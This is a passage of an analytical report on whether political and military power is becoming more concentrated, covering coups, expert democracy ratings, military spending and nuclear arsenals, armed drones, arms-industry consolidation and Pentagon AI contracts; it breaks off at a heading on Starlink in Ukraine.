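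Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright estimated in 2017 that the share of dictatorships under personal rule had risen from 23 per cent in 1988 to about 40 per cent. Part of this increase came from the collapse of many one-party and military regimes around the end of the Cold War, which would have raised the share even if the number of personal dictatorships had stayed the same. The figures are therefore good evidence that the remaining dictatorships are more personal, but weaker evidence that more people live under personal rule. Even personal rulers need soldiers and police who will obey them, at least unless AI can do those jobs.

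Coups are much less common than during the Cold War. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. Attempts were most frequent in the 1960s and 1970s, and by the 2010s there were usually fewer than five a year. But since 2020, soldiers have seized power in Mali, Myanmar, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon, and in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in 2025. That is a clear increase from the previous decade, though still well below the rate of the 1960s.

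Coups can concentrate power quickly. Only six countries have had a larger one-year fall in the LDI since 2000 than the United States had in 2025, and five of those falls followed military coups. But a coup's effect depends on whom it removes. In 2023, soldiers in Niger overthrew an elected president, while soldiers in Gabon removed a president whose family had ruled since 1967. After elections in 2025, Gabon's score is close to its low level before the coup.

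Coups may become rarer because a dictator has already concentrated power, rather than because power is shared more widely. A dictator who has purged the officer corps and built his own guard is harder to overthrow.

### Are the experts too pessimistic?

*Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2023) tested whether democracy had declined globally, using indicators that need little judgement, such as how well governing parties do in elections. If leaders were making elections less fair, those parties should be losing less often. The paper found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade.

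Little and Meng considered two explanations for why these indicators differ from the experts' scores. Leaders may have switched to subtler methods that the indicators miss, or the experts may have become harsher after years of news about democracy in danger. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* notes that both could be true, but Little and Meng lean towards the second. They accept that democracy could be declining only in ways that require judgement to detect, but say that "this claim is not justified by existing evidence".

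V-Dem researchers reply that observable indicators have large errors and biases of their own. On a measure of election results, a president who takes over the television stations and then narrowly loses looks harmless, and an honest government that wins three times looks suspicious. Incumbents may also have become less popular. If so, they could be losing as often as before even though some are cheating more.

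*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) tested the charge of bias directly on 334 of V-Dem's experts. Of these, 88 per cent thought democracy had declined worldwide, and those who were more pessimistic about the world were also more pessimistic about the country they knew best. But the influence could run in either direction, because an expert on Hungary might judge the world by what happened there.

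To separate the two, the researchers asked half of the experts about the world first and the other half about their own country first. If global pessimism affects local judgements, the first group should have judged their own country more harshly.

| Average answer (0 = large decline, 1 = large improvement) | Own country first | World first | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy in own country | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
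| Restaurants in own country | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

The difference for democracy was not statistically significant, but thinking about global democracy did make the experts less positive about restaurants, which the researchers had included as an unrelated topic. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that the experts can keep general pessimism out of their judgements on their own subject.

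The experiment is weaker evidence than that conclusion suggests. The interval for democracy includes −0.08, so the bias could be as large for democracy as it was for restaurants. Changing the order of two questions is also a much milder treatment than years of alarming news. The researchers' other evidence is somewhat better, because the scores experts had given their countries were more strongly related to their views of local trends than to their views of global ones. V-Dem has an interest in the outcome, but the team registered its main analyses in advance and received comments on the design from Little and Meng.

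The experts may therefore be exaggerating the global decline somewhat, but bias can't explain El Salvador's abolition of term limits or the Kuwaiti emir's suspension of parliament in 2024, which are matters of public record. The dispute is about the typical country, where neither side has strong evidence of a large change. The finding that power has become more concentrated in a substantial minority of countries deserves much more confidence than the exact number of countries moving towards autocracy or the claim that global democracy is back to its 1978 level.

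### Is power harder to keep?

In *The End of Power* (2013), the Venezuelan writer and former minister Moisés Naím argued that power had become easier to win but harder to use and easier to lose. He thought established leaders could not control people as they once had, because people had become more numerous, more mobile and less willing to defer. For example, he wrote that in 2012 the governing party had a majority in parliament in only four of the 34 OECD countries.

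The effective number of parties is one test of the claim about parliaments. It uses the same formula as the effective number of actors, counting each party's share of seats as its share of power. The countries below illustrate two opposite trends and are not a representative sample.

| Effective number of parties in parliament | Earlier election | Later election |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 3.5 (1986) | 8.5 (2021) |
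| Germany | 2.5 (1983) | 4.3 (2025) |
| Spain | 2.3 (2008) | 3.4 (2023) |
| Hungary | 2.3 (2006) | 2.0 (2010) |
| El Salvador | 3.4 (2018) | 1.2 (2024) |

The first three countries fit Naím's thesis. Their governments have to bargain with more parties than before, any of which can bring down a coalition. But in Hungary and El Salvador, one party won enough seats to change the constitution on its own. Electoral rules can also concentrate power in parliament even when votes are spread among many parties. In Britain in 2024, Labour won 63 per cent of the seats with 34 per cent of the vote.

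The evidence on leader turnover is also mixed. The Financial Times examined ten major developed countries that held national elections in 2024, and governing parties lost vote share in all of them. But Vladimir Putin has led Russia since the end of 1999, and Alexander Lukashenko has led Belarus since 1994. Naím's thesis seems right about leaders who still face real competition, but it does not apply to those who have removed it.

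Naím wrote about this second group in *The Revenge of Power* (2022), which describes how leaders use populism, polarisation and disinformation to escape limits on their power. The two books can be reconciled, because a leader who struggles to govern and could easily lose office has more reason to weaken the courts and the press.

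## Is military strength spreading among states?

Military spending is less concentrated than it was fifteen years ago, because China, Russia and America's European allies have increased theirs much faster than the United States has. Military strength has spread more slowly than spending. Russia and the United States still own five-sixths of the nuclear warheads available for use, and few countries can build the most complex conventional weapons, however much they spend.

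### Who spends the money

Most comparisons use data from the independent Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). SIPRI (2026) estimates that states spent $2,887 billion on their armed forces in 2025, 2.9 per cent more than in 2024 after inflation. The United States spent $954 billion, China about $336 billion, Russia about $190 billion, Germany $114 billion and India $92 billion. These five spent 58 per cent of the total, and the top fifteen spent 80 per cent. American spending fell by 7.5 per cent, while spending in the rest of the world rose by 9.2 per cent.

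American military spending fell in 2025 mainly because the United States approved no new financial military aid for Ukraine, after approving $127 billion in Ukraine-related support between 2022 and 2024. SIPRI counts such aid as spending by the donor. The United States also invested more in its own nuclear and conventional weapons in 2025, and SIPRI expects the fall in total spending to be short-lived (*Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge*, 2026). Congress has approved over $1 trillion for 2026, and the figure could reach $1.5 trillion in 2027 under President Trump's budget proposal.

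In the HHI for 2025, the squared shares of the top five add up to

$$33.0^2 + 11.6^2 + 6.6^2 + 3.9^2 + 3.2^2 \approx 1{,}300$$

and the United States alone accounts for about 1,090 of that. All the other states together add only about 60, so the HHI is roughly 1,360 and the effective number of spenders is 7.4. In 2010, according to Perlo-Freeman, Ismail and colleagues, in *Military expenditure data, 2001–10*, the United States had 43 per cent of world spending. Their figures give an HHI of just under 2,000, or about five equal spenders.

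Comparisons going back to the Cold War are easier with only the fifteen largest spenders in each year. The HHI is higher for this group than for the whole world because each state has a larger share of a smaller total. The table uses dollar figures from SIPRI's database.

| Among the fifteen largest spenders | 1989 | 2010 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States' share (%) | 42 | 54 | 41 |
| Second-largest spender's share (%) | 28 (Soviet Union) | 8 (China) | 15 (China) |
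| Share of the other thirteen (%) | 30 | 38 | 44 |
| HHI | 2,640 | 3,100 | 2,110 |
| Effective number of spenders | 3.8 | 3.2 | 4.7 |

Military spending became more concentrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, then less so. Concentration probably peaked before 2010, since SIPRI put the American share of world spending at 48 per cent in 2005, during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The missing American aid to Ukraine in 2025 explains little of the decline in concentration since then. If the United States had spent as many dollars in 2025 as in 2024, the worldwide HHI would have been about 1,425 instead of 1,360.

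The United States could still reverse much of the trend by raising its military spending. If it spent $1.5 trillion in 2027 and other countries' spending kept growing at the 2025 rate, the HHI would return to about 1,770.

China's military budget has stayed at about 1.7 per cent of GDP since 2016, so its 62 per cent rise in real terms was in line with economic growth. In Europe, by contrast, Germany raised its military spending from 1.1 to 2.3 per cent of GDP. Worldwide, military spending has fallen as a share of output since the mid-1990s. Conversable Economist (2026) estimates that it has grown by about 120 per cent over that period, while the world economy has grown by about 180 per cent.

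Much of the recent dispersal is also within one alliance, NATO. Its 32 members account for 55 per cent of world military spending, and counting them as one actor would raise the HHI to about 3,200. Germany's rearmament therefore makes Europe less dependent on the United States, but it gives states outside NATO little reason to think military power has spread, unless the alliance breaks up. SIPRI attributes part of the increase in European spending to uncertainty over whether the United States would defend Europe.

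### What the money buys

SIPRI converts military spending into dollars at market exchange rates, which makes armies with low wages look small. Converting at purchasing-power parity (PPP) corrects for some of this. In 2010 the United States spent 5.9 times as much as China at market rates but only 3.3 times at PPP. In 2025 the ratio at market rates was 2.8, and the same PPP conversion, using the two countries' GDP figures, would lower it to about 1.3.

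Comparing military spending at purchasing power parity (PPP) probably makes China look too strong, because low prices for services such as haircuts do not necessarily mean low prices for jet engines. Perlo-Freeman and colleagues point out that India's military spending at PPP was twice that of Britain or France in 2010, but few analysts would suggest that it was acquiring twice the military resources. A better comparison would use one conversion rate for wages and another for weapons, but that requires detailed budgets that many governments do not publish.

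Currency movements can also hide real changes in spending. Japan's military spending rose by 61 per cent in real terms between 2016 and 2025, but by only about a third in current dollars, because the yen fell.

A yearly budget also leaves out the equipment a state already owns. SIPRI estimates that the Soviet Union spent about $219 billion on its military in 1990 and that Russia spent less than $8 billion in 1993. Part of that fall came from the collapse of the rouble and the independence of the other Soviet republics. Russia was much weaker, but it had not lost 96 per cent of its military strength, because it had inherited thousands of tanks and nuclear warheads.

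The same point favours the United States today. From 2006 to 2025 it spent about 3.6 times as much as China in current dollars, compared with 2.8 times in 2025 alone. But much of that money went on wages, fuel and wars rather than on lasting equipment such as ships and aircraft.

Some of the figures are also only informed estimates. About 79 per cent of Russia's national defence budget was classified in 2025. Our World in Data's *Military spending* repeats SIPRI's warning that its data are better suited to comparisons over time than to close comparisons between countries. The fall in concentration since 2010 is too large for these problems to explain, but they make any exact ratio between American and Chinese spending unreliable.

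### Nuclear arsenals

Nine states have nuclear weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates how many warheads each had in its military stockpile, which excludes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

| Warheads in military stockpiles | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 |
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 |
| China | 600 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 290 |
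| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 180 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 9,614 | 9,745 |

Nuclear warheads are far more concentrated than military spending. Russia and the United States hold 83 per cent of stockpiled warheads, or 86 per cent if retired ones are included. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) for stockpiles is about 3,540, equivalent to 2.8 states with equal arsenals.

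The total number of nuclear warheads, including retired ones, fell from 12,241 to 12,187 in 2025 because Russia and the United States are still dismantling old ones. The number available for use rose by about 130. Russia accounted for around 90 of those, largely because of a reassessment of its existing forces, so its increase is weak evidence of a sudden build-up. The growth in China, India and North Korea was smaller, but it fits a longer trend.

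SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) forecasts that the total number of nuclear warheads will start rising in the coming years, as dismantlement slows and states deploy new weapons faster. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, and France announced in March that it would enlarge its arsenal. China is expanding its arsenal fastest, but even if it passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as Russia or the United States has now.

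But warhead counts probably exaggerate the advantage of Russia and the United States. A state that can destroy a few of an enemy's cities may deter an invasion almost as well as one that can destroy hundreds, so North Korea's first 60 warheads changed its position more than another 60 would change Russia's. And by Kristensen and Korda's estimate, China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States.

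The number of nuclear-armed states has grown slowly. Five of today's nine had tested a weapon by 1964. The other four, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel (which does not acknowledge its arsenal), acquired weapons later.

### Why strength lags behind spending

A larger budget does not produce a stronger army in the same year. The government has to sign contracts, manufacturers have to expand their factories and hire workers, and soldiers have to learn to use what arrives. Weapons are also usually a minority of military spending. In 2025, France spent $21.1 billion of its $68 billion on equipment. Even approved aid moves slowly. By the end of 2025, the United States had paid out only about half of the $127 billion it had approved for Ukraine.

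New nuclear missiles show how long military spending can take to produce a usable weapon. America's Sentinel, which is meant to replace a missile first deployed in the 1970s, is at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its original cost estimate. The old missile will now stay in service until at least 2050. Russia's Sarmat is more than eight years late, and most of its test launches have failed. Kristensen and Korda attribute the American delay to poor contractor performance and unrealistic planning, and the Russian delay to sanctions, weak industry and the demands of the war in Ukraine.

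### Money and organisational change

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that a state's ability to adopt a new way of fighting depends on two requirements. The first is financial intensity, meaning how much each unit costs and whether the technology has civilian uses that help pay for it. The second is organisational capital, meaning an armed force's capacity to change its training, career paths and idea of what it is for. Horowitz judged this capacity by how much a force spends on experiments, how old it is and how narrowly it defines its main task. Old forces that define their task narrowly find change hardest.

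According to Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, a military innovation that is expensive but needs little reorganisation should spread to rich states, while one that is cheap but needs a lot of reorganisation should spread to young or flexible organisations, even poor ones. If an innovation is expensive and also needs a lot of reorganisation, few will adopt it, and the first to master it should keep a long lead. States that cannot adopt an innovation may look for an ally that has it, or for a cheaper way to counter it.

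Aircraft carriers support the theory. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, and by 1942 Japan and the United States had shown that carriers could decide battles at sea. But a carrier fleet needs trained pilots, deck crews, escorts and supply ships that can work together. Admirals who had built their careers on battleships also had to accept a smaller role for those ships. The Soviet Union had a huge navy but never operated carriers comparable to America's. China bought an unfinished Soviet hull in 1998, put it into service in 2012, and commissioned its first carrier with catapults only in 2025.

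North Korea's nuclear weapons are harder to explain. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require less reorganisation than carriers, so the theory predicts that rich states will acquire them first. Yet North Korea, one of the poorest countries in Asia, has about 60, while Germany and Japan have none. The theory describes what states can afford, but North Korea shows that a government that feels threatened enough may spend more than its income would seem to allow. Germany and Japan could afford the weapons but have relied on American protection.

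### Are complex weapons too hard to copy?

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued that the advantage of copying other countries' weapons has shrunk as weapons have become more complex. Many scholars had assumed that followers have an advantage because they can copy a finished weapon without the expense of the failed experiments behind it. But a modern fighter has a vast number of parts that affect one another, so a small flaw in one can ruin the performance of the whole aircraft. Finding and correcting such flaws requires specialised laboratories, suppliers and experienced engineers. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the working habits of teams, which spies cannot steal along with the blueprints.

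Britain's battleship HMS Dreadnought made older battleships obsolete in 1906, and Germany had comparable ships in service by 1909. China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter went much more slowly. The F-22 entered service in 2005 and the Chinese J-20 in 2017, at first without the powerful engine its designers had planned. This comparison supports the argument that advanced weapons have become harder to copy, although one ship and one aircraft can't show how fast the difficulty has grown in general.

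China's progress since then is the most important evidence against Gilli and Gilli's argument. In 2025 China tested prototypes of two sixth-generation combat aircraft, the J-36 and J-50, according to SIPRI. The United States only chose the design for its sixth-generation fighter, the F-47, that year. Prototypes reveal little about engines, sensors or software, so it is too early to say that China has caught up. But a country that depended on copying would not be testing new designs at about the same time as the leader. Gilli and Gilli could reply that China had to spend decades building the industries it needed, as their argument predicts. That would support their explanation of why catching up is difficult, but weaken the conclusion that the American lead will last.

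For most other states, the argument still seems right. They can buy advanced weapons instead of copying them, but a buyer often depends on the seller for spare parts and software updates. Britain, for example, plans to buy 12 American F-35A aircraft to carry nuclear bombs under NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements. The bombs would also be American and remain in American custody, so Britain could not use them without American consent.

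## Have cheap weapons and private suppliers weakened states' control of force?

Cheap drones have made it much harder for states to protect soldiers, ships and towns from attack, but they have rarely enabled an armed group to take territory from a capable army and keep it. Dependence on private suppliers is a separate problem, because a company that runs a satellite network can change the service in the middle of a war, whereas a government controls a tank once it has bought it.

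### Who has armed drones

The term "armed drone" covers several kinds of weapon. The largest are reusable aircraft, such as the American Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, which can stay in the air for about a day and fire missiles or drop bombs. One-way attack drones, such as Iran's Shahed-136, can fly well over 1,000 kilometres and explode on impact. First-person-view (FPV) drones are much smaller, and a pilot steers them into the target using video from an onboard camera. Armed groups also drop grenades from ordinary camera drones.

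For years only a handful of states, including the United States, Israel and Britain, operated large, reusable armed drones. Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) counts 48 states that operate them, about a quarter of the world's total, and 23 of those first acquired them from Turkey. Drone Wars UK campaigns against the trade in these drones. Its count leaves out one-way drones, so the number of states with armed drones of any kind is higher.

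Far fewer countries sell armed drones than buy them. According to the *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) from CNAS, a Washington think tank, Turkey, China and the United States made 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries between 2018 and 2023. Turkey made 65 per cent of the sales, China 26 per cent and the United States 8 per cent. Those shares give a market concentration index (HHI) of almost 5,000, about the same as two equal suppliers would, though Iran and Israel also export drones. Concentrated supply has done little to slow the spread of armed drones, because Turkey sells to almost any government that can pay.

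Some buyers can hardly use their drones. Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2025) cites a 2019 American military report that crashes and maintenance problems had left Iraq with only one working Chinese drone. Jordan put its Chinese drones up for sale. In Libya's civil war, foreigners probably operated the Turkish drones on one side and the Emirati drones on the other.

Armed groups with drones are harder to count. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), based on reports of political violence worldwide, finds that 469 non-state groups, including gangs and local militias, had used drones in an attack over the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. *Non-state armed groups in the sky*, from the Danish research institute DIIS, says just over 65 non-state actors are known to possess drones. The researcher Kerry Chávez and her colleagues identify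 57, according to allAfrica.

Much of the difference probably comes from how small groups in a few wars are counted. Myanmar alone has many local resistance forces, so counting each one gives a much higher total than counting only well-known organisations. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026* (2026) gives a still higher figure of 565 armed groups between 2018 and 2025, though this may include government forces. In an earlier count by the same institute, in Vision of Humanity's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict*, the number of non-state groups rose from six in 2018 to 91 in 2023. The number has clearly grown fast, but it is not known to within a factor of five.

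Data on attacks show the same growth within individual countries. The Guardian (2026) reports that ACLED recorded one drone attack in Colombia in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the country's defence ministry counted 333 that year. Infobae's *Drones del narco atacaron en 17 estados de México* (2026) reports that criminal groups have attacked with drones in 17 of Mexico's 32 states since 2021.

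Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo (2026), in *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups*, attribute the rapid spread of drones in Myanmar to commercial parts, freely available instructions and networks through which armed groups share what they learn. But states can learn in the same way. Andrea Carboni, ACLED's head of analysis, thinks Myanmar's rebels were ahead in armed drones until the army learned from them (quoted in Europa Press, *Cárteles, insurgentes y terroristas*, 2025). In Haiti, the gangs started using drones after the government and its private contractors did.

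### The cost of an attack and the cost of stopping it

Ukraine has gone furthest in replacing expensive weapons with cheap ones. President Zelensky says it produces 10 million drones a year and has set a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). A serving soldier and former member of parliament expects 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026, not counting bomber and interceptor drones (UA.News, *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year*, 2026). Neither figure is independent. Deliveries to the defense ministry have also risen, to almost 3.7 times those in the same period of 2025 (Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, 2026), although this figure measures procurement rather than the production described in the headline.

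A basic FPV drone costs around $500. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their targets. If 70 per cent fail, each hit costs about $500 / 0.3, or $1,700. Even if it takes five hits to destroy a tank worth several million dollars, the drones cost less than $10,000 in total. Watling and Reynolds thought small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed.

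The Houthis, an armed movement that controls north-western Yemen, used drones and missiles against shipping in and around the Red Sea from November 2023. Iran supplied many of the weapons. The Houthis attacked more than 100 merchant ships and sank four. Most container lines sent their ships around Africa instead, and Egypt's income from the Suez Canal fell by about 60 per cent in 2024.

| Weapon | Approximate cost per shot |
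|---|---|
| Small Houthi attack drone | $2,000 |
| Shahed-type long-range drone | $20,000 to $50,000 |
| American SM-2 ship-launched interceptor missile | $2.1 million |
| American SM-6 ship-launched interceptor missile | $4 million |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $2,500 to $5,000 |

An SM-2 therefore costs about 40 to 1,000 times as much as the drone it destroys, but this ratio leaves out the value of what the missile protects. If a drone has a probability $q$ of hitting a ship and a hit would do damage worth $D$, a working interceptor is worth its price if it costs less than $q \times D$. If a hit would do $100 million of damage, a $2.1 million missile is worth firing when the chance of a hit is above 2.1 per cent.

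The American navy could also afford the bill. By January 2025 it had fired about 120 SM-2 and 80 SM-6 missiles in the Red Sea, worth roughly $600 million, or less than 0.1 per cent of a year's military spending. The constraint was supply, because American factories were then making only about 125 SM-6 missiles a year. A state that expects to need the same missiles against China can't keep using them on drones. Defense News reports that interceptors are still among the largest shortages in NATO countries, and Ukraine also lacks enough to defend its cities.

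Defence is becoming cheaper too. Ukraine now shoots down some Shahed-type drones with interceptor drones that cost less than their targets. These interceptors don't stop ballistic missiles, and they need radar and trained crews near the target, so they would not have solved the navy's problem. But attackers had a large cost advantage in 2023 partly because defenders were using weapons designed to shoot down aircraft and missiles, and that advantage may shrink as defenders buy more suitable weapons.

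### Do drones overturn the advantage of capable armies?

In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Antonio Calcara and four co-authors argued that drones have not erased the advantage of stronger militaries. They described air warfare as a contest in which aircraft and air defences each try to find the other without being found. Large drones are slow and show up on radar, so they survive only if the defences are weak or if other forces jam, deceive or destroy those defences first, which requires the skills and equipment of a capable army.

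Calcara and his co-authors studied Libya, Syria and the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan. They rejected the popular claims that drones favour the attacker, let weak states match strong ones and make close combat unnecessary. Azerbaijan's drones destroyed many Armenian vehicles in the 2020 war, and many commentators concluded that drones had made tanks obsolete. Calcara and his co-authors pointed out that Armenia's air defences were mostly old Soviet equipment and that Azerbaijan had flown converted biplanes over them as decoys to make them reveal their positions.

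The war in Ukraine supports much of this. The TB2 did well in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, when Russian air defences were disorganised, and then largely disappeared from strikes near the front. Drones have not helped attackers much either. Russia took less than 1 per cent of Ukraine's territory in 2025 and lost a huge number of lives doing so. Infantry still has to occupy the ground, though Russian assault groups that once had dozens of soldiers now often have only a few, according to UA.News. In the 12-day war of June 2025, Iran launched about 1,000 drones at Israel, and almost none got through.

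The article is less convincing about small drones, which were a minor part of its evidence. It explains why a few dozen slow aircraft fail against good air defences, but radar and missiles designed for aircraft work poorly against thousands of drones a day, each the size of a dinner plate. Russia has one of the world's strongest armies, yet it cannot safely gather tanks within several kilometres of the front. Ukraine, with hardly any warships, used naval drones and missiles to drive Russia's fleet out of the western Black Sea. Both cases weaken the claim that drones don't help the weaker side.

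Calcara and his co-authors could reply that Ukraine itself has a capable army and that Russia soon made drones in similar numbers. Each side also keeps finding new ways to jam, net and shoot down the other's drones, which fits the co-authors' idea of a continuing contest. Their argument seems largely right. Drones have changed how capable armies fight and made it harder for them to advance, but there is little sign that a weak army can beat a strong one by buying drones.

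Scale is the main reason. Making 10 million drones a year, the rate Zelensky claims for Ukraine, means making about 27,000 a day, which requires factories, foreign aid and a state to organise it all. JNIM, the al-Qaeda affiliate in the Sahel, carried out about 80 armed drone strikes in all of 2025, up from fewer than ten in 2024, according to ACLED data in La Nouvelle Tribune's *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (2026).

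### Doing harm and holding territory

To hold territory, a group needs people to guard roads, collect taxes and punish those who help the enemy. Drones can support these people but not replace them. La Región's *El yihadismo bate récords de víctimas en África con drones* (2026) summarises a UN monitoring report that describes JNIM's drone attacks as rudimentary. The group mostly uses a modified Chinese camera drone, the DJI Mavic 3, to drop mortar rounds and hand grenades. JNIM began its ambush of a Malian and Russian convoy in September 2026 with drone strikes, but fighters on the ground carried out the assault.

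Drones have helped both sides capture the Malian town of Kidal. The army and its Russian allies took it from Tuareg separatists in November 2023, when Mali already had Turkish TB2 drones. In April 2026 the separatists took it back in attacks coordinated with JNIM. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that a Ukrainian drone specialist told CNN he had helped, though Ukraine denied any involvement in Mali in 2024. Drones may well have made the capture easier, but Tuareg rebels had held Kidal for most of the decade before 2023 without armed drones, because the state was weak there and they had local support.

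Armed groups have occasionally defeated governments, but none has used drones to defeat a state with a functioning army. The Taliban took Afghanistan in 2021 with hardly any drones, and the state there was already failing. The Syrian rebels who overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 had home-made drones, but his state was also failing already, and his army collapsed within two weeks at a time when Russia, Iran and the Lebanese group Hezbollah could do little to save it.

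States are also still involved in most of the fighting. ACLED finds that government forces took part in 74 per cent of violent events in 2025, the highest share since it began covering the whole world. In Africa, deaths from air and drone attacks rose from 4,221 to 5,980 in a year. Conventional air strikes, which only governments can carry out in large numbers, caused about 80 per cent of these deaths.

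But a group can deprive a state of control without gaining it. The Houthis made shipping companies avoid the Red Sea without ruling it, and seven weeks of American air strikes in 2025 ended in a truce that covered only American ships. According to Infobae, Mexican cartels use drones mainly against people living in disputed areas, whereas in Colombia the main targets are the security forces. A government that cannot protect a village has lost some of its control of force there, even if no rival governs it.

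Drones are unlikely to be the main reason wars have become harder to win. The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that 49 per cent of conflicts involving a state ended in a clear victory in the 1970s and only 9 per cent in the 2010s. Most of that decline came before armed groups had many drones.

### Larger arms companies

Armed groups can build simple weapons themselves, but governments buy complex ones from a small number of companies. According to a 2022 Pentagon report, the number of prime contractors for aerospace and defence in the United States fell from 51 in the 1990s to five by 2022: Lockheed Martin, RTX, Northrop Grumman, General Dynamics and Boeing. A prime contractor deals directly with the government and manages the other suppliers. Most of the mergers behind this decline followed the cuts in military spending after the Cold War, and in 1993 Pentagon officials told company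 leaders that many of their firms would not survive. *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-Producing and Military Services Companies, 2018* (Fleurant, Kuimova and colleagues, 2019) describes another wave of mergers in 2017 and 2018, when budgets were rising and companies wanted to improve their chances of winning new programmes.

Internationally, American firms' share of arms revenues has fallen, but by less than the headline figures suggest. *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-Producing and Military Services Companies, 2024* (Scarazzato, Tian and colleagues, 2025) puts the 100 largest companies' arms revenues at $679 billion, of which American companies earned $334 billion. The 2018 ranking left out Chinese firms for lack of data, while the newer one includes eight, with revenues of $88.3 billion. The table excludes these eight firms.

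| Share of the Top 100's arms revenues (%) | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| American companies, as published | 59 | 49 |
| American companies, without Chinese firms | 59 | 57 |
| Five largest companies, as published | 35 | 31 |
| Five largest companies, without Chinese firms | 35 | 36 |

Including Chinese firms therefore explains roughly three quarters of the fall in the American share. Removing eight firms leaves 92 in the 2024 ranking, but their replacements would be too small to change the result by more than about a percentage point. The remaining decline is consistent with the rise in European military spending. European companies' arms revenues grew by 13 per cent in 2024, compared with 3.8 per cent for American ones.

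SIPRI plans to publish its figures for 2025 on 7 December 2026. The Defense News ranking for that year, which uses different methods, puts the total at $700 billion, up from $629 billion. American companies still hold the first four places.

With these revenues, the HHI for the 100 companies is only about 320, the same as if 31 equal-sized firms shared the market. This low figure makes the industry look far more competitive than it is, because a government that needs a nuclear submarine cannot choose among 100 suppliers. In 2018 Northrop Grumman bought Orbital ATK, a leading maker of solid-fuel rocket motors. The next year Boeing withdrew from the competition to build the Sentinel nuclear missile, complaining that its rival now owned a key supplier. Northrop Grumman won the contract as the only bidder. The Defense Department kept Sentinel despite its cost overruns because there was no alternative.

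Such a supplier can charge more and deliver late, but it doesn't decide whether the government fires the missile. The government is also almost its only customer for such weapons and can block its mergers. Lockheed Martin abandoned its purchase of Aerojet Rocketdyne, another rocket-motor maker, in 2022 after the Federal Trade Commission sued to stop it.

All these companies depend on materials from China. Scarazzato and colleagues estimate that it controls 60 to 70 per cent of rare earth mining and about 90 per cent of processing. Cheap drones also depend on China for many of their motors, batteries and cameras. Export controls are harder to enforce on small commercial parts, however. Nigeria strictly limits imports of civilian drones, yet jihadists there get them through smugglers.

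### New entrants and AI developers

The best-known newcomers are still small by military revenue. SpaceX was 77th in the 2024 ranking, with arms revenues of about $1.8 billion, double the year before but about 3% of Lockheed Martin's. Palantir, which makes software for combining and analysing data, and Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous weapons, were not in the Top 100. The ranking may understate their importance, because it counts only goods and services designed for military use, and these companies also sell general-purpose technology.

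New suppliers have clearly widened competition in some markets. In 2024 the US Air Force chose two drone makers, Anduril and General Atomics, over Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to develop the first drones meant to fly alongside its fighters. Before the Air Force certified SpaceX in 2015, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin launched nearly all large American military satellites. In April 2025 the Space Force assigned 28 future launches to SpaceX, 19 to the joint venture and seven to Blue Origin. Those shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman concentration index (HHI) of about 4,100, equivalent to 2.4 equal-sized suppliers, up from about one before 2015.

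Software may develop differently, because users find it hard to leave a system once it holds their data and their staff have learned to use it. In August 2025 the US Army combined 75 contracts for Palantir's products into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The army expects buying in bulk to lower prices, but it will find Palantir harder to replace if more of its units come to rely on the same system.

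In July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements for AI models with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. The combined maximum of $800 million is little more than 1 per cent of Lockheed Martin's annual arms revenue. But the department could still come to depend on a cheap model if it became essential to how officers plan operations. The suppliers are also not all independent of one another, since Elon Musk controls both xAI and SpaceX, another military supplier.

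So far, military AI seems to favour states that already have strong armed forces. The Institute for Economics & Peace describes an Israeli system that marked 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, with about 20 seconds of human review per strike and a known error rate of 10 per cent. These figures come from anonymous Israeli officers, and the Israeli army disputes that it uses AI in this way. Such a system needs surveillance of a whole population and aircraft ready to strike. Almost no armed group has these, even if it can get a comparable AI model.

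### Starlink in Ukraine

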